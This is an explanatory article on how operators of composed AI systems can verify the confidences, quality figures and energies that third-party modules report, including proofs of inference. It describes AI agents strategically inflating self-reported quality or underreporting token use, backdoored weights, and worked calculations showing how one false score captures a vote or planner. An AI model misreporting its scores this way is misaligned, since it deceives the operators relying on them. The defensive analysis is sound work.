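# Verifying the internal scores that third-party modules report in composed AI systems

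## Composed AI systems and the scores their parts report

A composed AI system is one that an operator assembles from separately built learned modules, combining their outputs into one result. The modules may be language models, image generators, small add-on networks or agents that carry out whole tasks, and they often come from different suppliers. Some suppliers hand over a module's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and the operator runs the module on its own machines. Others keep the weights and return answers over a network. Either way, the operator needs a combination rule, and many such rules rely on internal scores, which are numbers that the modules report about their own work. A score may describe how sure a model is of an answer, how well a candidate image fits a description, or how good an agent is at a kind of task. The operator does not directly observe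 what the scores describe, so one false score can lead the whole system to a wrong answer even when every other part works properly. Verifying an internal score means establishing, from outside the module, that the module reported the number it should have.

### Routers, voting agents and added energies

A router is the simplest case. It receives a task and passes it to one of several outside models, usually the one with the best stated quality at an acceptable cost. *LDP* (2026) describes a protocol for this kind of routing, in which every model has an identity card listing quality figures. Sunil Prakash, who designed the protocol, tested it on three small models with stated qualities of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.55 and typical response times of five, four and one seconds. The card did not explain how the 0.85 was obtained.

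A follow-up paper, *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026), examines that gap by simulating ten models with true qualities between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported their quality to within 0.02, and three overstated it by 0.35 to 0.45, enough to put them at the top of the ranking. Over 100 tasks, picking a model at random gave an average output quality of 0.68. Picking the model with the highest self-reported quality gave 0.55, because the three inflated models received every task. A router that knew the true qualities reached 0.95, which is an upper limit rather than an estimate of what a real certificate would achieve. Self-reported scores did worse than random selection in only ten of 36 variations of the set-up, mostly where at least 30% of the models inflated their scores by a moderate or large amount. In a trial with three real Claude models, self-reported scores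 also did worse than random selection (8.90 against 9.30 on a ten-point scale), but the trial covered only ten tasks and the judge was one of the three competing models.

In a second kind of system, the operator puts the same question to several agents and weights their answers by confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes how a system called ReConcile does this. Each agent votes for an answer and states a confidence, then the system adjusts the confidences to a common scale and picks the answer with the largest total. ReConcile also passes the reasoning of confident agents to those that disagree, so a high confidence affects both the vote and which arguments the other agents read. Some systems also produce a confidence for the group. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) does this for two agents, using the answers and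 confidences each gave before and after one exchange of arguments. The output is again an answer with a confidence, so a composed system can itself serve as a module in a larger one.

The third case is a generator that works with energies. An energy is a number that a model assigns to a candidate, and a lower energy means a better fit. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, give the example of a robot planner that adds three energies. One is low for physically plausible paths, another for paths that reach the destination, and the third for paths that avoid obstacles, so a path with a low sum meets all three requirements. Combining the energies doesn't require training a new model. Zhang, Murtuza-Lanier and colleagues (2025), in *Product of Experts for Visual Generation*, apply a related idea to images and video. They combine visual generators with vision-language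 models, graphics engines and physics simulators, also without further training.

### FlexOlmo and what its contributors supply

FlexOlmo, from the non-profit research institute Ai2, is the clearest current design for a model built from outside contributions. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed it so that organisations with confidential data, such as hospitals and financial firms, could improve a shared language model without handing the data over. The model is a mixture of experts, which means that each layer contains several sub-networks, called experts, and an internal router selects a few of them for each token (a short chunk of text, often part of a word).

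Every contributor starts from the same public model. It copies the part that will become its expert and trains the copy on its own data alongside a frozen copy of the public model, so that experts trained separately still work together. The contributor then gives the operator the expert's weights and a router embedding, a row of numbers as long as the model's internal representation of a token. The operator stacks the rows from all contributors. For each token, the merged model multiplies every row with the token's representation, turns the results into routing weights, and runs the highest-scoring experts, four out of eight in the full version. Each contributor therefore supplies the numbers that determine how often the system uses its expert.

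An honest contributor derives its row by averaging numerical summaries of documents from its private data and then refining the result during training. The operator cannot repeat that calculation because it never has the data. The contributor can also choose and supply a third item, a small set of public documents that resemble the private ones, on which the operator can tune the router after merging. In a four-expert version, this tuning raised the average score over 24 tasks from 46.7 to 47.8.

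In *Introducing FlexOlmo* (July 2025), Ai2 promised contributors attribution whenever the model uses their data to answer. This is a fair reward, but it also gives contributors a reason to want their expert picked. Shi and colleagues did not test how contributors with their own interests would behave, because they assembled the seven "closed" datasets themselves as stand-ins for real private ones. Outside groups have since adopted the design. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) reports on FlexMoRE, an adaptation by Danish researchers that replaces most of the full-size experts with much smaller ones. The researchers want national projects to train experts separately and users to download only the languages and subjects they need.

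### The common scores and what the operator sees

Confidence is a module's stated probability that its answer is right. A classifier can compute it, typically as the largest of the probabilities it gives to the possible labels. A language model can be asked for it. The agents in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), for example, attach to each answer a whole number from 0 (unsure) to 10 (certain). The operator sees the answer and the number, but not whether the number corresponds to anything in the model's computation. The operator can compare confidence with success only on tasks whose right answers it later learns. The quality figure on a router's identity card is a similar number that covers a whole class of tasks.

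A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to an output. For a passage of text, it is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Branch-Train-Merge, one of the methods that Shi and colleagues compared with FlexOlmo, uses log-probabilities to give more influence to the predictions of models that find the input text more probable. An operator who has a model's weights can compute every log-probability directly. If the
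model is a remote service, the operator can only rule out impossible values, such as a log-probability above zero or probabilities of competing tokens that add up to more than one, so many false reports would pass.

Energies are even harder to interpret. In Dai and Du's definition, the probability of a candidate x is exp(−E(x)) divided by Z, where E(x) is the energy and Z is the total of exp(−E) over all possible candidates. Usually nobody can compute Z. Adding the same constant to all of a module's energies changes Z but not the module's behaviour. An operator who receives an energy of 12 from a remote module therefore cannot tell whether 12 is high. The operator can compare it with the same module's energies for other candidates, but not with energies from another supplier's module.

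A routing weight is the share of the work, or of the result, that a router gives to a module. In FlexOlmo, the operator computes this weight itself and sees all of it, but can't see the data behind the router embedding. A reward is a number for how good an output or an action is; Dai and Du treat it as an energy with the sign reversed. Operators tend to use a learned reward where they have no easy way to test quality, so they also struggle to check whether the reward is accurate. They can see the candidate and its reward, but not the true quality that the reward is meant to estimate.

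### False scores and honest errors

A module's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the module is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Many honest modules are poorly calibrated. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* notes that language models often express high confidence in wrong answers, and it addresses this by training the agents to state better-calibrated confidences. ReConcile corrects the confidences after the agents report them. According to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), voting with corrected confidences did slightly better than voting with raw confidences or with none.

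Energies can also be wrong without deliberate misreporting. *Energy Generative Modeling* (2026) describes two small models trained on different clusters of points. The researchers combined the models' energies so that samples should come from either set of clusters, but the samples favoured one set because of an offset of 0.023 between energies on a scale of about 62. Dai and Du show a larger distortion in an illustrated example, where skipping the normalisation gives the broader of two distributions a weight of about 0.72 instead of the one half it would have in an even mixture.

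A score is false, in the sense used here, when tampering or an incentive makes it differ from what the agreed module would have reported if built and run honestly. None of the scores above is false in this sense. An operator may be unable to tell a false score from an honest error. Prakash points out that a model's stated quality of 0.95 may come from a benchmark or may have been inflated to attract work. The distinction still matters because an operator can measure a stable honest error and correct for it, but the same correction is much less useful against a supplier who can change the report afterwards.

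### Why modules calibrated alone go wrong together

Another source of honest error appears only when modules are assembled. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence Calibration for Systems with Cascaded Predictive Modules*, studied chains in which one module's output is the next one's input. Suppose one module reads the amount on a handwritten cheque and another predicts the account balance afterwards. The second module's supplier calibrated it on true amounts, but in the assembled system it receives the first module's readings, including any errors, so its inputs no longer resemble the calibration data. If the first module misreads 100 as 700, the second may perfectly predict the effect of a payment of 700 and still be wrong about the account.

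Gong and colleagues bound the system's error using two quantities. U is the change in the second module's output when it receives the first module's estimate instead of the true value. W is the second module's error when it receives the true value. The error of the whole system is never larger than U + W. An operator who wants an interval that contains the truth in at least 90% of cases can add the level that U stays below 95% of the time to the corresponding level for W. This requires test data for each module separately but none for the whole chain, and it produces wider intervals. In experiments on simulated chains and an indoor navigation task, intervals calibrated on the second module alone did not reflect the system's uncertainty, even with existing corrections for shifted inputs. The method assumes that the test data are sound, so it corrects unintentional miscalibration but does not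 protect against a supplier who provides misleading data.

Modules that work side by side have a related problem. A FlexOlmo expert learns its router embedding in competition with the public model only, without training alongside the other experts before the merger. Shi and colleagues compensate by adding a negative bias to each contributed expert's routing score. Without it, the average in the four-expert version fell from 46.7 to 45.8. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) reports a similar problem in diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step. Separately trained models matched a single shared model in accuracy on the individual conditions, but their combinations were slightly worse on simple two-dimensional data and much worse on images, where couches often crowded out everything else. The separate models held up better in one test outside the training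 range. Overconfidence in a composed system is therefore weak evidence that any supplier was dishonest, and a dishonest supplier can plausibly blame the composition.

### Four ways a score can be false

What an operator can do about a false score depends on where the falsehood enters and on who runs the module.

| Way | What happens | Example | Does the operator hold the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
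| Altered report | The agreed model computes the score and the supplier changes it before sending it | Prakash warns that delegates can misreport token use: suppose one spends 8,200 tokens on a task capped at 6,000 and reports 5,900 | No |
| Substituted model | The supplier runs a different model and reports that model's scores | Suppose a service sells answers from a large model, runs a cheaper one and returns the cheaper one's log-probabilities | No |
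| Built-in misreport | The supplied weights themselves compute a false score, always or on chosen inputs | Suppose a FlexOlmo contributor enlarges its router embedding so that its expert wins tokens it handles badly | Usually yes |
| Strategic report | An agent holds a sound estimate and reports another number because the report affects what it gains | An agent overstates its quality to attract work, the behaviour Prakash simulated | Either |

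An operator that holds the agreed weights and runs them itself prevents altered reports and substituted models. But the operator could still correctly compute a score that someone designed to mislead, including one that is wrong only on inputs the module's maker has chosen (a backdoor). Prakash assigned the inflation of strategic reports in the simulation, so the experiment measures how inflation affects routing but not how often real suppliers would inflate their scores.

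There are four views on what the operator should do. The first is to accept a score only with proof that the agreed model computed it. The second is to recompute a sample of the scores and compare them with the reports. The third is to score the outputs independently and limit how far any module's report can move the result. The fourth is to pay for reports so that the supplier or agent earns the most by reporting an honest number.

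## How one false score changes the system's answer

The damage a false score can do depends largely on the rule that combines the modules' outputs, and an operator should decide how much to spend on any of these remedies accordingly. A router that picks the highest score can send every task to one dishonest supplier, while averaging the modules' probabilities limits that supplier to a fixed share of the result. The operator chooses the rule, so it can work out most of these effects in advance.

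### When the highest score wins

Under this rule, the module with the highest score alone determines the system's answer. A dishonest supplier can therefore control the answer by reporting a score above the highest honest one. In Prakash's simulation, the three models with inflated scores all scored above the seven honest models. The results varied no more than the noise that the simulation adds to every output, so a single inflated model probably determined nearly all of the answer. The quality of the honest models had no effect on the outcome. Adding more good models would not have helped either, unless one of them could honestly report a score above the inflated ones.

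A short calculation limits the loss. Suppose that no supplier overstates its quality by more than some amount d. The winner reports at least as high a number as the best model does, so the winner's true quality is at most d below the best. If the best model has a quality of 0.95 and d is 0.15, the router still gets at least 0.80, which is well above the 0.68 from random selection. If d is 0.45, the guarantee drops to 0.50. (The honest models' own errors of up to 0.02 lower these figures slightly.)

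This fits the pattern across Prakash's 36 variations, which used pools of five, ten or twenty models, with between 10% and 70% of them dishonest. Routing by self-reported score did worse than random selection in ten variations, and most of those ten had overstatements of at least 0.25. With the smallest overstatements, of 0.10 to 0.15, it could still beat random selection, but it never matched routing by true quality. Self-reported scores are therefore of some use to an operator with reason to think that suppliers exaggerate only a little.

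The trial with real models gives weaker evidence of how much a false score harms the system's answers. It used Claude Sonnet, the smaller Claude Haiku, and a second copy of Haiku instructed to answer in one or two sentences. The restricted copy claimed a quality of 0.95 while the other two claimed 0.85 and 0.80, so the selection rule sent it every task, as it would have with any set of tasks. Random selection did better, averaging 9.30 out of 10, but sending every task to Sonnet, the best of the three, only matched that average. The tasks or the marking scale therefore can't have separated the models well.

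Prakash proposes that every quality figure should carry a label stating where it came from. There are four types of claim:

- A self-claimed figure comes from the module or its supplier, and nobody else has checked it.
- A runtime-observed figure comes from the system's own records of how the module performed on recent calls.
- An issuer-attested figure comes from a trusted third party, such as an organisation's evaluation service, which has to identify itself and date the result.
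- An externally benchmarked figure comes from an outside service that ran a standard set of tasks.

A router can then ignore self-claimed figures or give them less weight. Each label covers one skill, so a module may have a benchmarked figure for writing code but only a self-claimed one for creative writing. A label can also become outdated if the supplier updates the model after the test.

The simulation did not test an attestation system, because the router in its "attested" condition used each model's true quality. Prakash says a real system would still need, among other things, a way to identify issuers, signatures on the claims and rules for when the claims expire.

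A "verified" label is also just another report unless something backs it. In an earlier experiment in *LDP*, a language model combined the opinions of three other models on 15 tasks. In one condition, one of the opinions came with a confidence of 0.99 that was falsely marked as verified. The combined answers in that condition averaged 6.85 out of 10 for quality, compared with 7.65 when the confidences were accurate and 7.85 when none were shown. With so few tasks and such variable results (the standard deviation was 2.66 in the falsified condition), the drop could easily be chance. But accurate confidences brought no measurable benefit, so the operator of this system had little to lose by leaving them out. The damage from a false score also can't be calculated in advance here, because no fixed formula determines how the language model uses the numbers.

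Most agents currently don't advertise even a self-reported reliability figure. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, points out that the two main protocols for connecting agents and tools, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, let an agent list a skill but have no field for its success rate. A reliable agent and a poor one can therefore publish identical advertisements. Mittal proposes a description that others could check, such as a reliability of about 0.91 on a named test of stated size and date, lower for inputs beyond roughly 8,000 tokens, and valid for one version of the model for thirty days. Changing the model would invalidate the evidence. The proposal rests on economic argument rather than new measurements, but it shows which details a score of 0.91 omits when reported alone.

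### When agents vote by confidence

Voting seems safer because no single agent decides alone. How much safer depends on how the system converts each agent's reported confidence into the weight of its vote. The rule that works best when agents are honest is also the one a dishonest agent can exploit most.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and the agents make their mistakes independently. A vote from an agent that is right with probability p multiplies the odds of its chosen answer by p/(1−p). These factors multiply across agents, so their logarithms add, and each agent's vote should carry the weight log(p/(1−p)), known as its log-odds. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) derives this weight and credits it to Nitzan and Paroush. If all the agents are equally accurate, the weights are equal and a plain majority vote is best, as *Beyond Majority Voting*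 (2025) proves.

These results require p to be the agent's true accuracy. If the operator uses the agent's reported confidence instead, an agent that reports 0.6 gets a weight of 0.405 and one that reports 0.99 gets a weight of 4.595. The weights of eleven agents that report 0.6 add up to 4.460, so a single agent that reports 0.99 outvotes them all.

| Reported confidence | Weight | Opposing agents at 0.6 that it outvotes |
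|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.197 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 2.944 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 4.595 | 11 |
| 0.999 | 6.907 | 17 |
| 1.0 | unlimited | any number |

Suppose the agent reporting 0.99 is right only 60% of the time, like the others. If it honestly reported 0.60, the odds against its answer would be about 58 to 1, and the system would give that answer a probability of less than 2%. Because of the false score, the system gives it a probability of about 53% and adopts it.

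An agent's weight rises without limit as its reported confidence approaches 1. Each extra nine after the decimal point adds about 2.3, which equals the combined weight of between five and six agents reporting 0.6. At exactly 1.0 the formula divides by zero, so the software either fails or accepts that agent's answer whatever the others say. The agents in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* could state a confidence of 10 out of 10, and an operator who fed that into the formula as a probability would give an honest but overconfident agent complete control.

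The honest majority is stronger when a question has more possible answers. *Beyond Majority Voting* also covers questions with K options, where the weight becomes log((K−1)p/(1−p)) if every wrong option is equally likely. With four options, an agent at 0.6 has a weight of 1.504 and one at 0.99 has 5.694, so four agreeing agents can outvote the false report, compared with twelve on a yes-or-no question. Independent agents seldom pick the same wrong answer out of three, so their agreement is better evidence than it is with only two options.

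Systems such as ReConcile, which add up the confidences themselves, give a false report far less power. A report of 0.99, or even 1.0, beats one agent at 0.6 but loses to two, whose confidences total 1.2. This protection makes the system less accurate when the reports are honest. If an agent is right 99% of the time and two agents at 0.6 disagree with it, the odds favour the first agent by 44 to 1, yet the system sides with the other two. No rule can make full use of a true 0.99 and also resist a false one, because the two reports look the same.

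All these figures assume that honest agents make independent mistakes, and real ones often don't. Mittal notes that agents with similar training data and prompts tend to fail on the same inputs in the same way. In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, Stan and Napoletano (2026) studied councils of three language models that propose, challenge and concede answers, and found that unanimous councils were wrong 18% of the time. The models in their main council had measured reliabilities of about 0.74, 0.68 and 0.68 on yes-or-no claims. If their mistakes were independent, unanimous answers would be wrong only about 7% of the time. Eleven honest agents that oppose a false report may therefore provide much less evidence than their number suggests.

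### When the system averages probabilities or raw scores

Some systems ask each module for a probability for every possible answer and combine the lists. A linear pool takes a weighted average of the probabilities. A logarithmic pool averages their logarithms, converts the averages back to probabilities, and rescales them to add up to one. The choice of pool matters most when a module reports probabilities close to zero or one. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of one expert who assigns two outcomes probabilities of 0.001 and 0.999 and another who assigns 0.5 to each. The logarithmic pool gives about 0.03 and 0.97, whereas the linear pool would give about 0.25 and 0.75.

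If the first expert now reports one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the logarithmic pool's probability for the first outcome falls from 0.03 to 0.001, while the linear pool's hardly changes. In a linear pool, a module cannot move a probability by more than its own weight, so one of ten equally weighted modules can move it by at most 0.1. In a logarithmic pool, a module with any positive weight can rule out an outcome by giving it a probability of zero. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats this veto as an advantage because it lets every member block an outcome that it finds unacceptable. The veto is an advantage when the member has good grounds for it, but a module that falsely reports zero also blocks the outcome.

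A system can also average the scores of several language models at each token. Before a token is picked, each model computes a raw score, or logit, for every candidate, and these can be averaged if the models share a vocabulary. In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared this with other ways of combining models. They took five versions of the same seven-billion-parameter model, each specialised in a different subject, and added a sixth, made harmful by, for example, fine-tuning it on wrong answers or reversing the reward in its training. Over ten datasets, the worst average losses in performance were 21.72% and 34.99% for two routers, and 4.79% and 7.08% for two systems in which the models read each other's text. Averaging the logits caused no average loss, which Yang and colleagues attribute to each model's small coefficient in the average.

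Another logit rule in the same experiments did much worse on some tasks. It starts from the best model's logits and adds a multiple of the difference between them and the weakest model's logits, which pushes the result away from the weakest model's predictions. With a harmful model in the group, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 0.565 to 0.220. The rule presumably treated the harmful model as the weakest, so that model's logits had a large influence with the sign reversed.

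Averaging did well in the experiments, but that result does not cover forged scores. The harmful models gave bad answers without forging their scores, so their logits stayed within the range that a language model normally produces. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) examines averaging without that restriction, in training spread over many machines. Each machine sends a proposed update to a central server, which averages the updates. The paper proves that a single Byzantine machine, meaning one that may send anything at all, can set any weighted sum to any value, as long as its own weight is not zero.

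The proof is one line of algebra and applies to any scores that an operator adds or averages. Suppose five modules have equal weights and four of them report 2, 3, 2 and 3 for some candidate. The fifth can make the average 100 by reporting 490, because 10 plus 490 is 500 and a fifth of that is 100. If the operator halves the fifth module's coefficient, a larger report has the same effect. Calculating the report that hits an exact target requires knowing the other reports, but any large enough number will make one candidate win. A small coefficient therefore protects the operator only if something also limits the size of the reports.

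Taking the median provides such a limit. Blanchard and colleagues note that when fewer than half the reports are false, the median always lies between two honest values. In the example, it would stay between 2 and 3 whatever the fifth module sent. The median works here because all five modules estimate the same thing.

### When energies add up

Modules that contribute energies usually measure different things, which makes it harder to limit the effect of a false report. Suppose the robot planner described earlier is choosing among three paths, and path C runs into an obstacle. The planner chooses each path with probability proportional to exp(−E), where E is the path's total energy.

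| | Path A | Path B | Path C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical plausibility | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reaching the destination | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Avoiding obstacles, honest report | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Total with the honest report | 3 | 3.5 | 7 |
| **Probability with the honest report** | **0.62** | **0.37** | **0.01** |
| Avoiding obstacles, false report | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Total with the false report | 3 | 3.5 | 1 |
| **Probability with the false report** | **0.11** | **0.07** | **0.82** |

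The obstacle module lowered one energy by 6, which multiplies the odds of path C by exp(6), or about 403. If the planner always took the path with the lowest total instead of choosing at random, lowering that energy by slightly more than 4 would be enough to make it choose path C. The negative value does not reveal the false score, since adding 2 to all three of the module's energies would make them positive without changing the probabilities.

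A module can also block a good candidate. If the obstacle module reported correct energies for B and C but an energy for A that was 10 too high, path B would get a probability of about 0.97. This is the same veto as in the logarithmic pool, because an energy is a negative log-probability plus a constant, so adding energies multiplies probabilities.

Taking the median of the energies would not help. The correct energies for path C are 1, 1 and 5, with a median of 1. Paths A and B also have medians of 1, so the planner could not distinguish path C, which leads to a collision, from the two safe paths. The planner works only if the obstacle module can overrule the others, but that also lets a false report from the module change the planner's choice.

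Restricting the range of the energies helps only a little. If the operator limited every energy to between 0 and 5, the module could still falsely report 0 for path C. Path C's total would then be 2 and its probability about 0.63, so it would still be the most probable path. The operator would also need to know the module's normal range, and Dai and Du warn that separately trained energies have no common scale, so the operator has to choose a weight for each one when combining them.

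Because the energies have no fixed scale, a module can report false ones and still rank the candidates correctly. Suppose the destination module multiplies its energies by ten and reports 10, 15 and 10. It still ranks path B last and the other two equal, so a test of the ranking alone would find nothing wrong. But the supplier has in effect chosen how much its module counts in the sum. The module now adds 5 more to path B's total than to the others, instead of 0.5, and the probability of path B drops from 0.37 to below 0.01.

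### When a constant matters

When the system sums the modules' energies, a supplier gains nothing by adding the same constant to all of its own. If the obstacle module adds 100 to its energies for all three paths, the totals become 103, 103.5 and 107, and the probabilities do not change.

A supplier can gain a great deal by lowering the energies its module reports when the operator wants candidates that satisfy any one of several modules. For example, an image system might accept pictures in either of two styles, with a module for each. Dai and Du describe the usual rule for this, the soft minimum, in which the combined energy is −log(exp(−E₁) + exp(−E₂)) and stays close to the lower of the two energies. Suppose the two modules start with equal shares of the output. If the first module's supplier subtracts 3 from all its energies, exp(−E₁) becomes about 20 times as large for every candidate.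 The odds that an output comes from that module's distribution rise by the same factor, and its share goes from one half to about 95%.

The operator can't discover this by testing the module alone, because the constant doesn't change the pictures the module generates. To notice the shift, the operator would have to compare the two modules' normalising totals, Z. Dai and Du mention ways to estimate the difference between the two values of log Z, but these need another round of learning.

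They also describe a way to avoid the problem, in which the operator sets each module's share, picks a module at random in those proportions, and draws a sample from it. The system never compares one supplier's energies with the other's, so a constant has no effect. This stops working when the operator combines the mixture with something else, such as a third module that penalises unsafe images. The sampler then has to evaluate the energy of the whole mixture, and the constants matter again.

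### When a false score does little harm

In some systems the false score has no effect on the answer. Mittal gives the example of a task that passes through three agents, each right 85% of the time, which makes the final result right only about 61% of the time. Suppose one of the agents reports 85% but is right only 60% of the time. The true figure for the chain is then about 43%. If the operator had no other agent to use and would have accepted the result anyway, the false score makes the operator too optimistic but doesn't change the answer. The harm begins when someone acts on the estimate, for instance by skipping human review of any result with an estimated accuracy above 60%.

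A false score also does little damage if the modules are nearly interchangeable, since a router that picks the wrong one loses only the difference between them. The damage is also small if a later stage checks every proposal, as in speculative decoding, where a large model checks the tokens that a smaller model drafts. If all suppliers exaggerate by the same amount, the highest score still belongs to the best module. But an operator can't count on equal exaggeration, because a supplier that exaggerates slightly more than the rest gets all the work.

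When the system adds up its modules' energies, whether a false report can change the answer depends on how far the leading candidate is ahead without the suspect module. If the operator limits each module's energies to a range of 5, one module can change the difference between two candidates by at most 5. A candidate that leads by more than 5 on the other modules' energies will win whatever the remaining module reports. The operator can test this by leaving out each module in turn. In the planner example, the totals without the obstacle module are 2, 2.5 and 2, so paths A and C are tied and the obstacle module alone decides between them. The operator can use this test to find which report most needs checking, but not to determine whether that report is false.

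The operator can also stop using self-reported scores and weight each module by its record. Stan and Napoletano do this for their councils by estimating each model's reliability from questions with known answers, of which about 25 were enough. They keep the estimate between 0.05 and 0.95 before converting it into log-odds, so the largest possible weight is 2.944. A model with that weight can still outvote seven agents at 0.6, but it only gets the weight by answering correctly. When they shuffled all the self-reported confidences in 4,500 recorded deliberations, none of the council's results changed.

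This method can make even a hostile module useful. In the tests, a model that persistently argued for wrong answers had a measured reliability of about 0.18 to 0.24, compared with 0.55 to 0.66 for the honest models. The log-odds of a reliability below 0.5 are negative, so the hostile model's support for an answer counted against it. Accuracy was sometimes higher with the attacker than without one, because the consistently wrong model's support helped identify wrong answers.

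The protection depends on the module behaving the same way before and after the operator measures it. Stan and Napoletano point out that attackers who change places between questions defeat the simpler version of their method, which keeps one reliability figure for each place in the council. A module that answers honestly during the measurement and turns hostile afterwards keeps the same weight until the operator measures it again.

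## First view: require proof that the agreed model computed the score

On the first view, an operator should accept a score from a remote module only with proof that the agreed model computed it, because a module's good record protects the operator only while the supplier still runs that module. The supplier publishes a short fingerprint of the model's weights once, then attaches a proof file to each score. The operator checks the file against the fingerprint, and the check fails if the supplier changed the score or ran a different model.

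The main advantage of requiring a proof is that the supplier can keep its weights private. A company that sells access to a model has good reason not to share the weights, and an operator can't recompute the scores without them. A proof lets the operator check the scores anyway, and anyone can verify the proof at any later time. Because each score can have its own proof, the method could catch even a supplier who falsifies one score in a million. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) compares proofs with trusted hardware, re-execution by other parties and statistical fingerprints, and argues that only proofs rest on cryptographic assumptions alone.

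### How a supplier proves a score

The supplier starts by committing to its weights. One common method is to hash small blocks of weights, turning each block into a short code, and then hash the codes in pairs until only one remains. This last code is the fingerprint, and changing any weight would change it. The supplier can later reveal one block and show that it belongs to the fingerprint by supplying the few codes that connect them.

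The supplier must then run the model in exact arithmetic. Ordinary inference uses floating-point numbers, which the chip rounds after each step, so the result depends on the order of the additions. The same model can give slightly different scores on two runs, and a single changed token alters all the text after it. Solberg's system, Sable, uses an integer-only version of the model with a fixed rule for every rounding step.

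Next, the supplier writes each multiplication and addition in the computation as an equation linking its inputs to its result. Some steps, such as taking an exponential, don't fit into simple equations. For these, as *zkComposer* (2026) explains, the supplier shows that every input-output pair it used appears in a public table.

The proof has to compress billions of equations because nobody could check them one by one. Much of this work relies on a method called sumcheck. Suppose the supplier has committed to the numbers 3, 1, 4 and 2 and claims that they add up to 10. The formula 3 + x − 2y gives these four numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1.

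1. The supplier adds the formula's values for y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, 4 + 2x. The checker puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 4 and 6, and confirms that they add up to 10.
2. The checker picks a random value for x, say 5, which turns the supplier's expression into 14.
3. The supplier sends the original formula with x = 5, which is 8 − 2y. The checker puts in y = 0 and y = 1, gets 8 and 6, and confirms that they add up to 14.
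4. The checker picks a random value for y, say 7, and gets −6. The supplier then uses the commitment to show that the committed formula really gives −6 at x = 5 and y = 7.

A supplier who claimed a total of 12 would need a different first expression, such as 5 + 2x. At x = 5 this gives 15 instead of 14, so the supplier would also have to falsify the next expression and would end up with a value that contradicts the commitment. The supplier could escape detection only if a false expression matched the true one at the random point, which almost never happens when the checker picks from an enormous range of numbers.

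Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of about a billion terms needs only 30 rounds. The supplier can derive the random numbers from a hash of everything it has sent so far, so the two sides don't have to exchange messages live, and the proof is a file. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that checking such a file takes milliseconds to seconds and that producing it is the bottleneck.

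The operator learns only the exact statement that the supplier proves. A language model computes a log-probability for every candidate token before it picks one, so the scores are already part of the computation. But the proof systems for language models mostly cover the generated text, so an operator who relies on log-probabilities would have to ask for a statement that includes the reported number. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closest. It proves that a committed model reaches a claimed value of its training objective on inputs that an auditor chose. A similar proof could support the quality figure on a router's identity card, with the operator choosing the test questions after the supplier has committed to its weights.

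### What exact arithmetic does to the scores

Switching to an integer version of a model also changes its scores. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the usual version at 86.3% of positions. Solberg also measured the gap between the raw scores of the two leading answers to multiple-choice questions. In the integer versions of three models, before an improvement to two of them, this gap was off by 1.8 to 2.3, enough to change the odds between the two answers by a factor of six to ten. The models still answered nearly as many questions correctly, and after the improvement, two Qwen3 models scored at most 1.6 points below their usual versions.

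A vote weighted by log-odds would be more sensitive to this change than a count of right answers. The proof guarantees nothing about the original model, so the operator has to agree on the integer version and calibrate that version's scores.

A supplier can't avoid the problem by answering in ordinary floating point and producing the proof afterwards. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, also uses an integer version of its model. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that researchers checked 192 ordinary floating-point replies and none matched the integer version's highest-scoring token at every position.

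*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to prove that ordinary floating-point serving, including random sampling, was done correctly. The system needed 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and part of the argument that it keeps the weights secret has not yet been proven.

### What zero-knowledge adds

Sable's proofs reveal some values from inside the computation, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would be enough to reconstruct the weights. The system is therefore meant for models whose weights are already public. It's still useful for these models, because an operator who knows a model's weights may be unable to tell whether a remote service is running that model.

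A zero-knowledge proof convinces the checker that the statement is true and reveals nothing else. The supplier keeps everything else hidden by mixing random values into the commitment and the proof's messages. The first view depends on this property whenever the weights are private.

Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its architecture, and that the time a proof takes could leak information about the weights. Each commitment also hides the weights for only a limited number of proofs. Solberg puts the limit at 688,127 batches of proofs, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 requests per batch, after which the supplier has to prepare a new commitment.

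### Why softmax and other non-linear steps cost so much

Matrix multiplication takes up most of a model's normal running time, but it is a sum of products, which sumcheck handles well. Softmax is much harder to prove. It turns raw scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the total, and neither operation fits into simple equations. The supplier has to break every value into pieces, look them up in tables, and prove that the lookups are correct.

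Language models also use softmax on a very large scale. In each layer's attention step, the model compares each token with the tokens before it, several times in parallel. With 512 tokens and 32 parallel comparisons, the grid of scores has about 8.4 million entries per layer. In *zkLLMPoT*'s tests on four models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, softmax took 56% to 64% of the proving time. The main matrix multiplications outside attention took 4.1 to 6.0 seconds, out of a total of 41 to 59 seconds.

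Part of this overhead may be unavoidable. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis, measured an overhead of 110 to 190 times per non-linear operation and derived a theoretical lower limit that matches it up to a constant factor. If the derivation is right, better engineering can reduce the overhead but can't remove it.

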